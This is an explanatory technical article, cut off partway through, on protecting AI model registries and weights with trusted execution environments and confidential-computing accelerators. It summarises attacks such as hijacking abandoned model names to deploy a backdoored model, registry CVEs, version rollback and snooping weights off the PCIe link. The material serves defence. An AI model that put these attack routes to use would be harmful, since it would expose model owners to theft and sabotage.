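# Trusted Execution Environments for Model Registries and Model Weights on AI Accelerators

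## What a model registry and a trusted execution environment are

A model registry is a record of the AI models that a machine or an organisation holds. It lists each model's name, version, permissions and status, along with data for checking that each file is the right one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Registries come from the practice of managing machine learning, and TEEs come from computer security. Both become relevant when a company wants to run a valuable model on a computer it does not control.

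AI companies commonly rent accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs) in other firms' data centres. The company keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the hardware (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026).

### One model on someone else's server

Take a model with 200 billion parameters. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that the model learned in training, and whoever has them and the architecture (the layout of the computation) can run the model. At 16 bits each, which is two bytes, they fill

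200 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 400 × 10⁹ bytes = 400 GB.

The weight files are stored on the drives of a server with eight GPUs, next to the registry that describes them. The registry and the stored weights together make up the local repository. To answer questions, the server copies the weights into the GPUs' own memory, putting 50 GB on each GPU if it splits them evenly.

Three parties have a stake in this server. The model owner trained or adapted the model, the operator owns or runs the machine, and the user sends prompts and receives outputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for this kind of service, assumes that none of the three trusts the others: the owner wants to hide the weights from the operator and the user, the user wants to hide the prompts from the owner and the operator, and the operator wants to be able to assure both that it cannot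 see the weights or the prompts. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a hospital that runs a licensed model on its own premises is both operator and user.

### What a registry entry holds

In MLflow, an open-source registry program, a registered model has a unique name and a series of numbered versions. Each version has tags, such as "validation_status: approved", and a link to the training run that produced it. Teams can also refer to versions by aliases, which are movable labels. For example, a team can point the alias "champion" at version 1, direct its production systems to "champion", and later switch all of them to another version by moving the alias. The weights may be stored outside the registry. Kubeflow's *Model Registry*, a similar program, stores only descriptive data and the address of the files.

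Suppose the entry for the 400 GB model lists its name, version number (7), file location, a short fingerprint of the files' contents, the owner's signature, the programs that may run the model and its status, "approved". Version 6 is still on the disk, but the owner found a flaw in it and marked it "withdrawn".

All of this fits in a few kilobytes and is of little use to a thief, who wants the 400 GB of weights. But a saboteur may not need to change the weights, because moving one alias from version 7 back to version 6 returns the flawed model to service.

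Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can replace a model by taking over its author's name. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, identifies each model by its author and title, and an author's name becomes available again when the author deletes the account. Google's Vertex AI platform still offered some models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded their own model under the old title, and hid in it a program that opened a connection back to them. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment in which it ran. The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google now scans daily for orphaned models, but any system that fetches a model by name and checks nothing else remains vulnerable.

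Registry software also has ordinary bugs. NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a missing permission check in MLflow that let attackers overwrite other users' stored files, including models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another MLflow flaw that let an outsider with no login write a false file path into a model's entry. The server would then return whatever file was at that path. On the example server, that file could be the weights if the registry program had permission to read them. So even an owner who cares only about theft needs to protect the model's entry.

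People can't find tampering by reading the weights, either. Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights". Unlike a strange line of code, which a reviewer can spot, a few thousand altered numbers among 200 billion look like all the others.

### Why disk encryption is not enough

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, distinguishes three states of data in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Data is at rest in storage, in transit on a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Encryption is routine for data at rest and in transit, but difficult for data in use.

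Ordinary disk encryption helps if someone steals a drive from the server. But while the server is running, its operating system holds the disk key and decrypts files for any program with sufficient rights, and the operator's administrators have full rights. NCC Group's *Encryption at rest* describes the standard objection that such encryption does not protect against an attacker who has gained legitimate access to the data. The operator in the example has that access from the start.

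The owner could go further and encrypt the weight files under a key that the operator has never seen, which would protect them on disk. But inference, which means running a model on a user's input, consists largely of multiplying the input by the weights, and the chip needs the unencrypted weights to do that. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The key therefore has to reach the server, and the weights have to be decrypted in its memory. Without further protection, a cloud operator can freely read the memory of the virtual machines it hosts, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

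The weights are also exposed for a long time. Jain and colleagues point out that a server loads them once, at start-up, and keeps them in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. In ordinary deployments, the weights cross the link between the main processor and the GPUs unencrypted. The same paper cites an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network without loss using only the traffic on that link.

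### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or 400 GB of weights. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The hash is the "short fingerprint" in the registry entry. A program can check the files on the disk by hashing them and comparing the 32-byte result with the entry.

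Comparing hashes does not protect against a saboteur who can write to the registry, because that person can replace the file and the hash together. Digital signatures make such a replacement detectable. The owner creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one. Only the private key can produce a signature over a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that applies signatures to models. It lists every file in the model (weights, configuration and so on) with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. Swapping one file, or pairing the weights of one version with the configuration of another, therefore breaks the signature.

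However, a signature proves only who signed a version, not whether the signer still approves it. The owner's signature on version 6 stays mathematically valid after the withdrawal. Replacing the current version with an old, validly signed copy is called a rollback, and signatures alone do not detect it.

Secrecy requires encryption, which comes in two kinds. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast enough for 400 GB, but the owner must get the key to the server without showing it to the operator. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, so that anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the private key can decrypt it. This solves the problem of delivering the key, but it is slow and suits short messages.

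Engineers encrypt the weights with a symmetric key of, say, 32 bytes, then encrypt that key with another key to produce a wrapped key. The encrypted weights and the wrapped key can both sit on the operator's disk, while the key needed for unwrapping stays in a key service, which releases decryption keys only under set conditions. The secrecy of all 400 GB of weights then depends on who can unwrap the 32-byte key. The owner wants only the approved program on that machine to be able to do so. On an ordinary server, cryptography cannot guarantee this, because the administrator can read the key from the program's memory.

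### The closed part of the machine

A TEE fills this gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment that provides a level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view, add to, remove or alter the data in use inside it, or change the code that runs there. Unauthorised parties can include the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the administrators and the owner of the hardware. The stated aim is that attacking the TEE should not be "economically or logically viable", though the consortium concedes that an attack may be viable for nation states and some academic institutions.

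The processor achieves most of this by encrypting memory. ANSSI describes a three-step cycle. The processor decrypts data from the memory chips with a key that belongs to the running workload. The workload computes on the plain data, isolated from other code. The processor then encrypts the data again before it returns to memory. The key stays in the hardware, where no software can reach it, so an administrator who copies the contents of the memory chips gets only encrypted data. When the closed area is a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, it is called a confidential virtual machine, and existing software can run in it without changes. On the example server, the registry program and the software that loads and runs the model would go inside. The GPUs are separate chips with their own memory, so the protection has to extend to them too. Otherwise, the weights leave the closed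 area as soon as the model starts running.

The host is everything on the machine outside the TEE. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A TEE removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from that base, but the processor and every program inside the TEE remain in it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the simplest failure, in which the protected program sends its data to another server, by accident or by design, and confidentiality is lost without anyone breaking the encryption.

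Accounts of TEEs disagree about physical attacks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that such hardware is tamper-proof against physical access. ANSSI's paper contradicts this, stating that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from the threats they commit to stopping. The consortium expects a TEE to resist someone who plugs in a device or listens on a bus, but excludes long, invasive attacks on the chip. ANSSI's account is safer to plan by because it relies on the vendors' own commitments and because the server in the example is in the operator's building.

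### Measurement, attestation and the root of trust

A TEE protects any code that runs in it, whether that code is the owner's loader or the operator's spyware. The owner therefore needs to know what code the TEE is running before sending it a key.

The first ingredient is a measurement, a hash of the code and configuration that went into the TEE. A computer starts in stages: code in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and folds the result into a protected register:

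new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next stage)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. A bootloader that has been tampered with is therefore recorded before its first instruction runs, and it has no practical way to return the register to the value that an untampered boot would have produced. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, also stress that a stage must not be able to alter the record about itself.

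The register records the state at startup. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, says that on ordinary computers the guarantee from measured boot lasts only until unknown software is loaded, which eventually happens. Confidential virtual machines have a similar gap because, according to ANSSI, they can add memory pages after launch that the measurement does not cover. The usual remedy is to have the measured code refuse to start anything without a valid signature.

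The owner can't rely on a measurement from a remote server without proof of where it came from, which attestation provides. The owner's checking program sends the server a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and that number, using a key tied to the chip. The program then verifies the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's public key, confirms that the report contains the random number it sent, and compares the measurement with the values the owner has approved. The random number prevents the operator from recording a good report and replaying it later from a machine running something else.

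Every other check in the chain depends on the root of trust, which is the hardware and the key fixed in it. Nothing beneath the root can verify it, so the owner has to rely on the manufacturer. If such a key leaks, whoever holds it can sign convincing reports for a machine with no protection.

Birkholz and colleagues list protecting machine learning models as a standard use of attestation, with the decryption key released only after the check succeeds. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but the owner still has to decide which measurements deserve a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that can serve many different models. The measurement then identifies the loader, but not whether it loaded version 7 or version 6 of a model. That depends on the registry,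 which needs its own safeguards.

### Four properties of exclusive control

Exclusive control means that only approved code can read or change the repository, and only named key holders can approve code. It consists of four properties, and a system can have some without the others.

| Property | What it requires | A failure on the example server |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Only approved code can read the weights | An administrator copies 400 GB out of memory |
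| Integrity | Nobody else can alter weights or entries without detection | Someone swaps a weight file or edits the path in an entry |
| Freshness | The data in use is the latest version | The operator restores an old disk image in which version 6 is still "approved" |
| Authority | Only the named key holders can approve code, models and changes | An employee with the wrong permissions moves the production alias |

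Secrecy and integrity correspond fairly closely to what a TEE offers for data in use. A TEE does not by itself protect copies elsewhere, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup of the weights may defeat the whole effort.

Trusted execution environments protect freshness less reliably. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists rollback and replay among the areas where protection varies by chip. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani et al., compares four commercial designs and finds that the documentation for two of them does not specify any protection against replay. Even a chip that protects its own memory against replay does not protect the disk, where the operator can restore last month's files with their signatures intact.

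Authority depends very little on hardware. A TEE enforces an approval whether or not the right person gave it, so the owner has to decide who holds the signing keys and who may change the rules under which the key service releases its keys.

Availability is missing from the table because TEEs do not guarantee it. The operator can shut the machines down, and encryption cannot prevent that. Bertani et al. mark denial of service against the protected virtual machine as out of scope for all four designs. The safeguards can also make outages more likely. If owners do not trust the operator, ANSSI advises them to keep the key service at another site, but notes that a failure of either site, or of the link between them, then stops the whole system. An owner who needs the model to stay up has to arrange that separately, through a second copy of the repository on another operator's machines or a contract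 that penalizes downtime.

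## Choosing the adversary and the hardware boundary

An owner who wants to run the 400 GB model on someone else's server has to decide whom to keep out before choosing hardware. The available designs differ mainly in whom the owner must still trust, and a design that stops a hacker may not stop a technician who can open the server.

### Five adversaries at one server

The adversary may be another tenant, who rents a separate virtual machine on the same hardware and tries to access a neighbouring one. A remote intruder has broken in over the network and gained administrator rights over the host. A dishonest operator has those rights from the start and also chooses the firmware, the drivers and the machine that runs the model. A technician may have no password but can open the case, remove parts and plug in others. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how attackers might steal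 the most advanced models, mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. A state may own the data centre, or be able to give orders to the company that does, so it has the operator's rights and the technician's access as well as its own laboratories.

An attacker's position and skill are separate matters. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, sorts adversaries by position into six classes, from query-only users to the service provider. It does not rank the classes, because each can see things that another cannot. RAND ranks attackers by resources in five "operational capacity" categories, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Each category has all the abilities of those below it. A model owner needs both descriptions, because a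 junior technician ranks low on RAND's scale but has closer physical access to the GPUs than most intelligence agencies.

Zhou and colleagues also evaluated 50 defences and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's help. A model owner on a rented server is in much the same position, because the operator has to buy suitable chips, switch on their protected mode and pass along the attestation reports. The owner therefore relies on a possible adversary to set up the defence, and on attestation to check whether the operator has done so.

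### What RAND's upper levels require

RAND pairs each category of attacker, OC1 to OC5, with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND's experts assessed 38 methods of attack and judged eight probably infeasible for anyone below OC4.

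TEEs enter at SL4, with three conditions:

- The TEE must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and exist nowhere else.
- The TEE may run only signed code that somebody has specified and audited in advance, and this code may output the model's responses but never the weights or the key.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the physical condition. The condition on keys is also stricter than common practice. A key service outside the machine holds a copy of the key, so an owner who uses one does not meet RAND's condition as worded, however well the service is run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more permissive and accept either a key service that responds only to an attested TEE or a key generated inside the TEE. Under RAND's condition, if the only key disappears when the TEE shuts down, the owner has to reload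 the weights from another copy, which needs its own protection.

SL4 affects the building as well as the chips. RAND wants no untrusted equipment in the room with the weights, which rules out any cloud service that cannot offer a separate room. It also wants hardware to cap everything the protected system sends out, at perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Models still work fairly well when each weight takes only 4 bits, so RAND advises counting the size at 4 bits per weight. For the example model that gives

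200 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 100 GB,

and 5 per cent of this is 5 GB a year, or about 160 bytes a second. That is roughly 25 English words a second for all users together, before the further tenfold safety margin that RAND recommends. A busy eight-GPU server produces far more text. RAND's experts argued over such caps: some thought them very useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. For a model of this size with many public users, the arithmetic favours the sceptics, at least on cost. A hospital with a few dozen users could live with the cap more easily.

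Later work has mostly added to these levels rather than changed them. A further RAND report applies the same five levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model, and does not revise the levels for weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, describes the top adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with up to $1 billion. RAND considered only theft of the weights, but the draft also covers integrity and availability, which includes sabotage such as editing a registry entry.

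In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says organisations can now build SL5 facilities for running trained models. These would use proven technologies, including data links that physically carry traffic in only one direction. Organisations must accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, and urges interested parties to start on detailed designs and prototypes. This option helps model owners who control the building, but does little for an owner who rents eight GPUs in someone else's data centre.

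RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, and largely does not cover a state that owns the machine. RAND warns that protection will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations on their own soil.

### Disguised work on an untrusted accelerator

Designs differ in where they draw the protected boundary. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented in February 2026, compares 51 designs for accelerator TEEs. Of these, 42 rely heavily on a TEE in the main processor, and 43 suit only one type of accelerator. Many lack memory encryption and so cannot withstand physical attacks. The survey lists only four as industry designs, so an owner has few products to choose from.

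One approach gives the accelerator no protection at all and treats it as hostile. Slalom, a scheme that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019, shows how a processor TEE can still get useful work out of such a chip. Suppose the next step is to multiply an input matrix X by a weight matrix W. The TEE picks a random matrix R and sends the accelerator X + R, using arithmetic in which the sum reveals nothing about X. The accelerator returns (X + R)W. The TEE, which has worked out RW in advance, subtracts it:

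(X + R)W − RW = XW

The accelerator might return a false answer Y. To catch this, the TEE keeps a secret random vector s and checks whether Ys = (X + R)(Ws). Multiplying by a vector takes far less work than multiplying two matrices, and a wrong answer has only a tiny chance of passing. But every input needs a fresh R, and computing RW in advance takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE hands off.

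Slalom hides X, which comes from the user's prompt, but not the weights W, so all 400 GB would be unencrypted in the GPUs' memory. It therefore suits a user who sends private prompts to a public model, but not an owner who needs to keep the model secret.

Some later schemes disguise the weights as well. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues) describes a family of these schemes for phones, in which the accelerator receives encrypted or obfuscated weights for the linear layers (the matrix multiplications) and the processor TEE computes everything else. The program must then leave and re-enter the TEE repeatedly as it moves through the layers, disguising and restoring the data each time. Other schemes give the accelerator the first layers unprotected.

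The trusted computing base is small, consisting of the processor, its firmware and the code in the TEE. Processor TEEs and ordinary accelerators are both commercially available, but the owner would have to build the disguising software from research.

### A confidential virtual machine joined to a protected accelerator

NVIDIA's design puts a TEE at both ends of the link between processor and accelerator. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such a system, the weights arrive encrypted at the confidential virtual machine, where the loading program decrypts them and re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator. The accelerator then decrypts them. In NVIDIA's design, they go into what Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls a Compute Protected Region, a part of GPU memory that hardware firewalls prevent the host from accessing.

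Plaintext weights therefore exist only in the confidential virtual machine during loading and in the protected memory of the eight GPUs afterward. The host has access only to encrypted data.

The trusted computing base is the largest of any design that keeps the operator out. It includes the main processor and its security firmware, the whole operating system inside the virtual machine, NVIDIA's driver, and the GPU with its firmware. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) object in *ASCEND-CC* that each added component is one more thing that can fail, and that side-channel attacks have already broken the guarantees of processor TEEs.

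Sources differ on how far the GPU protects itself because they address different questions. In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify designs by the location of the controlling hardware, and they place NVIDIA's H100 among those with control on the accelerator. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues consider what happens if the host is compromised, and they say that memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell, a later generation, depend on the processor's TEE. The second question matters more to an owner. The confidential virtual machine handles the weights in plaintext, so an attacker who breaks it exposes them whatever the GPU does.

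According to Thiergart and colleagues, the vendors still exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so the condition that RAND set in 2024 remains unmet. However, this design is available in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and is large enough for the example model.

### The accelerator as the only trusted part

Removing the main processor from the trusted computing base takes an accelerator that can defend itself. Dhar and colleagues built a prototype on Huawei's Ascend 910A, an NPU (neural processing unit, a chip specialised for neural networks), by modifying its firmware. It works as follows:

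1. The chip starts from firmware that the manufacturer has signed, measures it, and proves its identity with a key in its own hardware.
2. The model owner and the user each set up an encrypted channel to the chip. The host carries the encrypted weights and prompts but cannot read them.
3. The chip removes the host's access to the memory that holds them.
4. Only then does it decrypt the weights and prompts and run the model.
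5. It encrypts the result before it lets the host reach that memory again.

Software on the host still draws up the chip's task list, so a malicious host could add a task that copies the weights out. To prevent this, the chip checks before the model runs that nobody has altered the task list or the small program behind each task. Dhar and colleagues call this task attestation. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the protection slowed inference by 0.91 per cent for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028 per cent for one with 8 billion.

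Plaintext weights exist only on the NPU, and the trusted computing base is the NPU and its firmware. The threat model excludes side channels and denial of service, and each chip serves one tenant at a time. The design's main weakness is scale, because the largest models tested had 13 billion parameters and each chip has 32 GB of memory. The example model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the links between them would need protection too.

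Graphcore's design for its IPU, another AI chip, also excludes the host. Dhar and colleagues say that a special compiler in a clean room turns the model into an encrypted, authenticated program, which the owner sends directly to the chip. They criticise the design for needing extensive hardware changes and for ruling out interactive work. The hardware changes are a serious obstacle for anyone who does not make chips, but the lack of interactive work matters little to an owner who serves one fixed model.

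A more recent proposal is *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference* (2026), a technical disclosure (a short public record of an invention). It describes an ASIC (a chip built for one purpose) that decrypts the model with secrets held inside the chip and blocks the host from its memory. A user can exchange keys directly with the chip, so the host cannot read the prompts either. Again, only the accelerator and its firmware need to be trustworthy.

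Thiergart and colleagues want this kind of hardware for SL5. Under their draft, the accelerator controls access to its own memory, and even a fully privileged host cannot override that control. The accelerator must cut off the host's access before decrypting and finish encrypting before restoring it, as the Ascend prototype does. They also require separate key storage that the host cannot reach, encrypted links between accelerators, tamper protection for the computing cores and memory, and a signature on every piece of code that runs.

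Signatures alone would not be enough, because an attacker could combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They see promise in the Ascend prototype's task checking and in running only large, merged programs that somebody has verified not to leak, alone or in combination. Merged programs need no help from the chip maker but make more work for the owner's engineers.

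An owner can't simply order this design. The Ascend version is a research prototype on modified firmware, the IPU version needed new hardware, and the ASIC exists as a published description. Thiergart and colleagues advise organisations to approach chip makers while a chip's architecture is still being designed, because such features take years to develop. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for their 2028 or 2029 target.

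### An ordinary accelerator attached to an isolated virtual machine

A cloud provider can also attach an accelerator with no TEE of its own to an isolated virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this bridging, since the accelerator becomes an extension of the processor's protected area. The weights are then in plaintext in the virtual machine, on the link and in the accelerator's memory. Their protection depends on the layer beneath the virtual machine, which must assign the accelerator to the right customer and prevent anyone else from accessing it.

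Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds this layer itself, using a combination of hardware and software called the Nitro System. AWS designed it so that its own operators cannot access customers' virtual machines, and promises this in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that such promises are hard for outsiders to verify, though a third party has reviewed this design. Customers can rent it today, and existing software needs little change.

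The trusted computing base, however, includes AWS. A rogue employee should not be able to read the weights, but AWS designs the Nitro hardware and writes its firmware, so the company could change both. AWS's Trainium accelerators run in servers built on the same system, so a model owner who rents them must trust AWS in the same way.

Google's arrangement for its own TPU accelerators has a similar limit. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an assessment that Google commissioned from NCC Group, examined a service that processes data from users' phones on a "Hardened TPU Platform". The servers around the TPUs run in processor TEEs. The service is meant to prevent a rogue administrator from obtaining user data, even one with hypervisor rights on any number of internal servers. The assessors concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk unless Google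 "as a whole organization" decided otherwise. For example, Google could have its central gatekeeper program approve a modified server that copies the data out. The assessors considered this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data.

That service protects users' data while Google runs the models. It is evidence that a TPU can be part of a carefully guarded system, but it does not let another company hide its weights from Google.

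In the survey by Wang and colleagues, AMD's contribution is SEV-TIO, a 2023 industry design for the processor side that extends AMD's confidential virtual machines to attached accelerators. Intel's counterpart is TDX Connect. Either mechanism also needs an accelerator that can isolate its own memory and attest to that isolation. An owner considering AMD's GPUs should therefore ask which GPU models can do this, because SEV-TIO support on the processor does not prove that the GPU can.

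These cases show an advantage of NVIDIA's design that comes mostly from who makes the chips, not from the engineering. When a cloud company rents out NVIDIA GPUs beside Intel or AMD processors, it did not make the chips that keep it out, so it would need a flaw, a leaked key or a manufacturer's help to betray the owner through the hardware. With Trainium or TPUs, the cloud company also designs the accelerator.

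### Phones and edge chips

In phones and small industrial computers, the processor and the accelerator are usually on one chip and share memory. Arm's TrustZone, the standard TEE on such chips, divides the processor into a "secure world" with its own small operating system and a "normal world" for everything else. Moon and colleagues report that the secure world typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to accelerators. The example model is more than 12,000 times too large for that memory.

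In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) fit small image-recognition models into TrustZone on an NVIDIA Jetson board, running them only on the CPU although the board has a GPU. The model's distributor burns a secret into fuses on the chip. Only the secure world can read the secret, from which it derives the decryption key. The device can therefore start without an internet connection, but the model's owner cannot refuse the key at a later start, for instance after withdrawing a version. The design aims to stop an attacker with full control of the normal operating system, but does not cover invasive physical attacks.

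ASGARD, built by Moon and colleagues, includes the accelerator in the protected boundary. A small trusted hypervisor reassigns the NPU from the phone's main operating system to a protected virtual machine. Plaintext weights sit in the device's ordinary memory, and the hypervisor's access rules keep other software out. The trusted computing base includes the hypervisor, all the software in TrustZone's secure world, the protected virtual machine and the chip. Moon and colleagues cut the virtual machine to about 17 MB. In the best case, the protected model ran 1.36 per cent faster than the unprotected one, because they had cut the number of switches in and out of the TEE from 13 to 2.

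ASGARD runs on a commercially available Rockchip processor, and its code is public. It resists only software attacks, so its threat model excludes an attacker who steals the phone and taps its memory chips. That is a serious omission for a device that people carry with them.

### Matching the adversary to the design

If the owner of the 400 GB model fears only other tenants and remote intruders, an ordinary accelerator under a well-run isolation layer may be enough, and it is the easiest to deploy. If the operator is also a possible adversary, the practical choice today is a confidential virtual machine joined to an accelerator with its own TEE. No vendor claims its product can stop a technician with time and tools, so protecting against one requires locked rooms, guards and inspections controlled by someone other than the operator. This is hard to arrange when a hospital is its own operator,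 because it owns the room. Against a state that owns the machine, the safest course is to keep the weights out of its reach.

In the table, "yes" means that the designers claim to keep the weights secret from that adversary.

| Adversary | Disguised work (Slalom) | Confidential virtual machine and accelerator TEE (NVIDIA) | Accelerator TEE alone (Ascend prototype) | Ordinary accelerator attached (AWS Nitro type) | Edge chip (ASGARD) |
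|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | No added protection | Yes | Yes, with one tenant per chip | Yes | Yes |
| Remote intruder with administrator rights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the provider's own layer holds | Yes |
| Dishonest operator | No | Yes, against software attacks | Yes, if the operator did not make the chip | Rogue employees only | Software attacks only |
| Technician with physical access | No | No, although the link to the GPU carries encrypted data | Taps on the link only | No | No |
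| State that owns the machine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Room for the 400 GB model | Yes, but in plaintext | Yes, on eight GPUs | Untested; at least 13 chips | Yes | No |

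## How an AI accelerator closes its memory to the host

On an ordinary server, the host can read and change almost anything on a GPU. The GPU's memory and control registers (small storage cells that set how the chip behaves) appear to the processor as ranges of addresses, which an administrator can read or write. The host also supplies the GPU's firmware and carries all commands and data to it over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode has to close all these routes to the host while letting one confidential virtual machine use the GPU.

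Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the mode for NVIDIA's customers, but most of the firmware behind it is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University give a much more detailed account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which reconstructs the design on an H100, a Hopper GPU. They added logging to the public source code of NVIDIA's driver, placed modified libraries beneath the closed parts to record their calls, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its software could attach only one to a confidential virtual machine, so their measurements cover a single GPU.

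### Signed firmware

The operator turns the mode on by changing a setting stored on the GPU's board, and the change takes effect at the next reset. Three small processors on the GPU, separate from its arithmetic cores, then carry out most of the mode's operations. The foundation security processor starts first and checks firmware. The system processor manages the chip and exchanges messages with the driver. The security processor, which NVIDIA calls SEC2, checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory.

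Gu and colleagues describe the start-up of an H100 as follows:

1. Code in the GPU's read-only memory checks the signature on the foundation security processor's firmware. On boards that carry a separate security chip, that chip checks it too.
2. The driver in the confidential virtual machine puts two more pieces of firmware, a small loader and a resource manager, in memory that the host can read and change. It sends the foundation security processor the loader's address, hash and signature.
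3. The foundation security processor copies the loader, verifies NVIDIA's signature on it and runs it.
4. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the system processor.

The host could alter either file while it is in open memory, but the signature check would then fail. The GPU copies each file before checking it, so the host also cannot swap the file between the check and its use.

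An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the owner still needs the version numbers in the GPU's attestation report.

It is unclear which processor switches the chip into confidential mode. NVIDIA's engineers said in a talk that the foundation security processor does this, while NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors have to be trusted anyway.

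### A master secret and 44 keys

Next, the driver and the system processor open a session under a standard protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). It includes a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In the classic version, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The GPU picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises what it received to the power of its own secret number:

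(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

The host sees both messages but has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ from them. It could still intercept them and run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. The driver must therefore verify that it is communicating with a genuine GPU. This check relies on a key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture.

The result is a master secret, from which the two sides derive all the keys for their traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

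| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| System processor | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| Security processor (SEC2) | 6 | Work from application software (2), work from the kernel drivers (2), commands to wipe memory (2) |
| Copy engines, which move bulk data | 32 | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 levels of privilege |

Each direction has its own key, so the host can't send the GPU's output back to the GPU as if it came from the virtual machine.

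Breaking into the virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection, partly because the virtual machine holds the other copy of every key and has full rights to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues list a dozen papers that describe flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines.

The keys last only as long as the session. If the driver unloads, they are lost, and a new session can start only after a reset that wipes the GPU's memory. NVIDIA provides a small background program that keeps the driver loaded while the GPU is idle. Without it, the owner could have to load all 400 GB again after an idle moment.

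### The firewall over the control registers

The host reaches an H100's control registers through a 16 MB window of addresses called BAR0. In confidential mode, a firewall that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler hides most of that window. To measure the effect, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that plays the part of a hostile administrator and reads the entire window, four bytes at a time:

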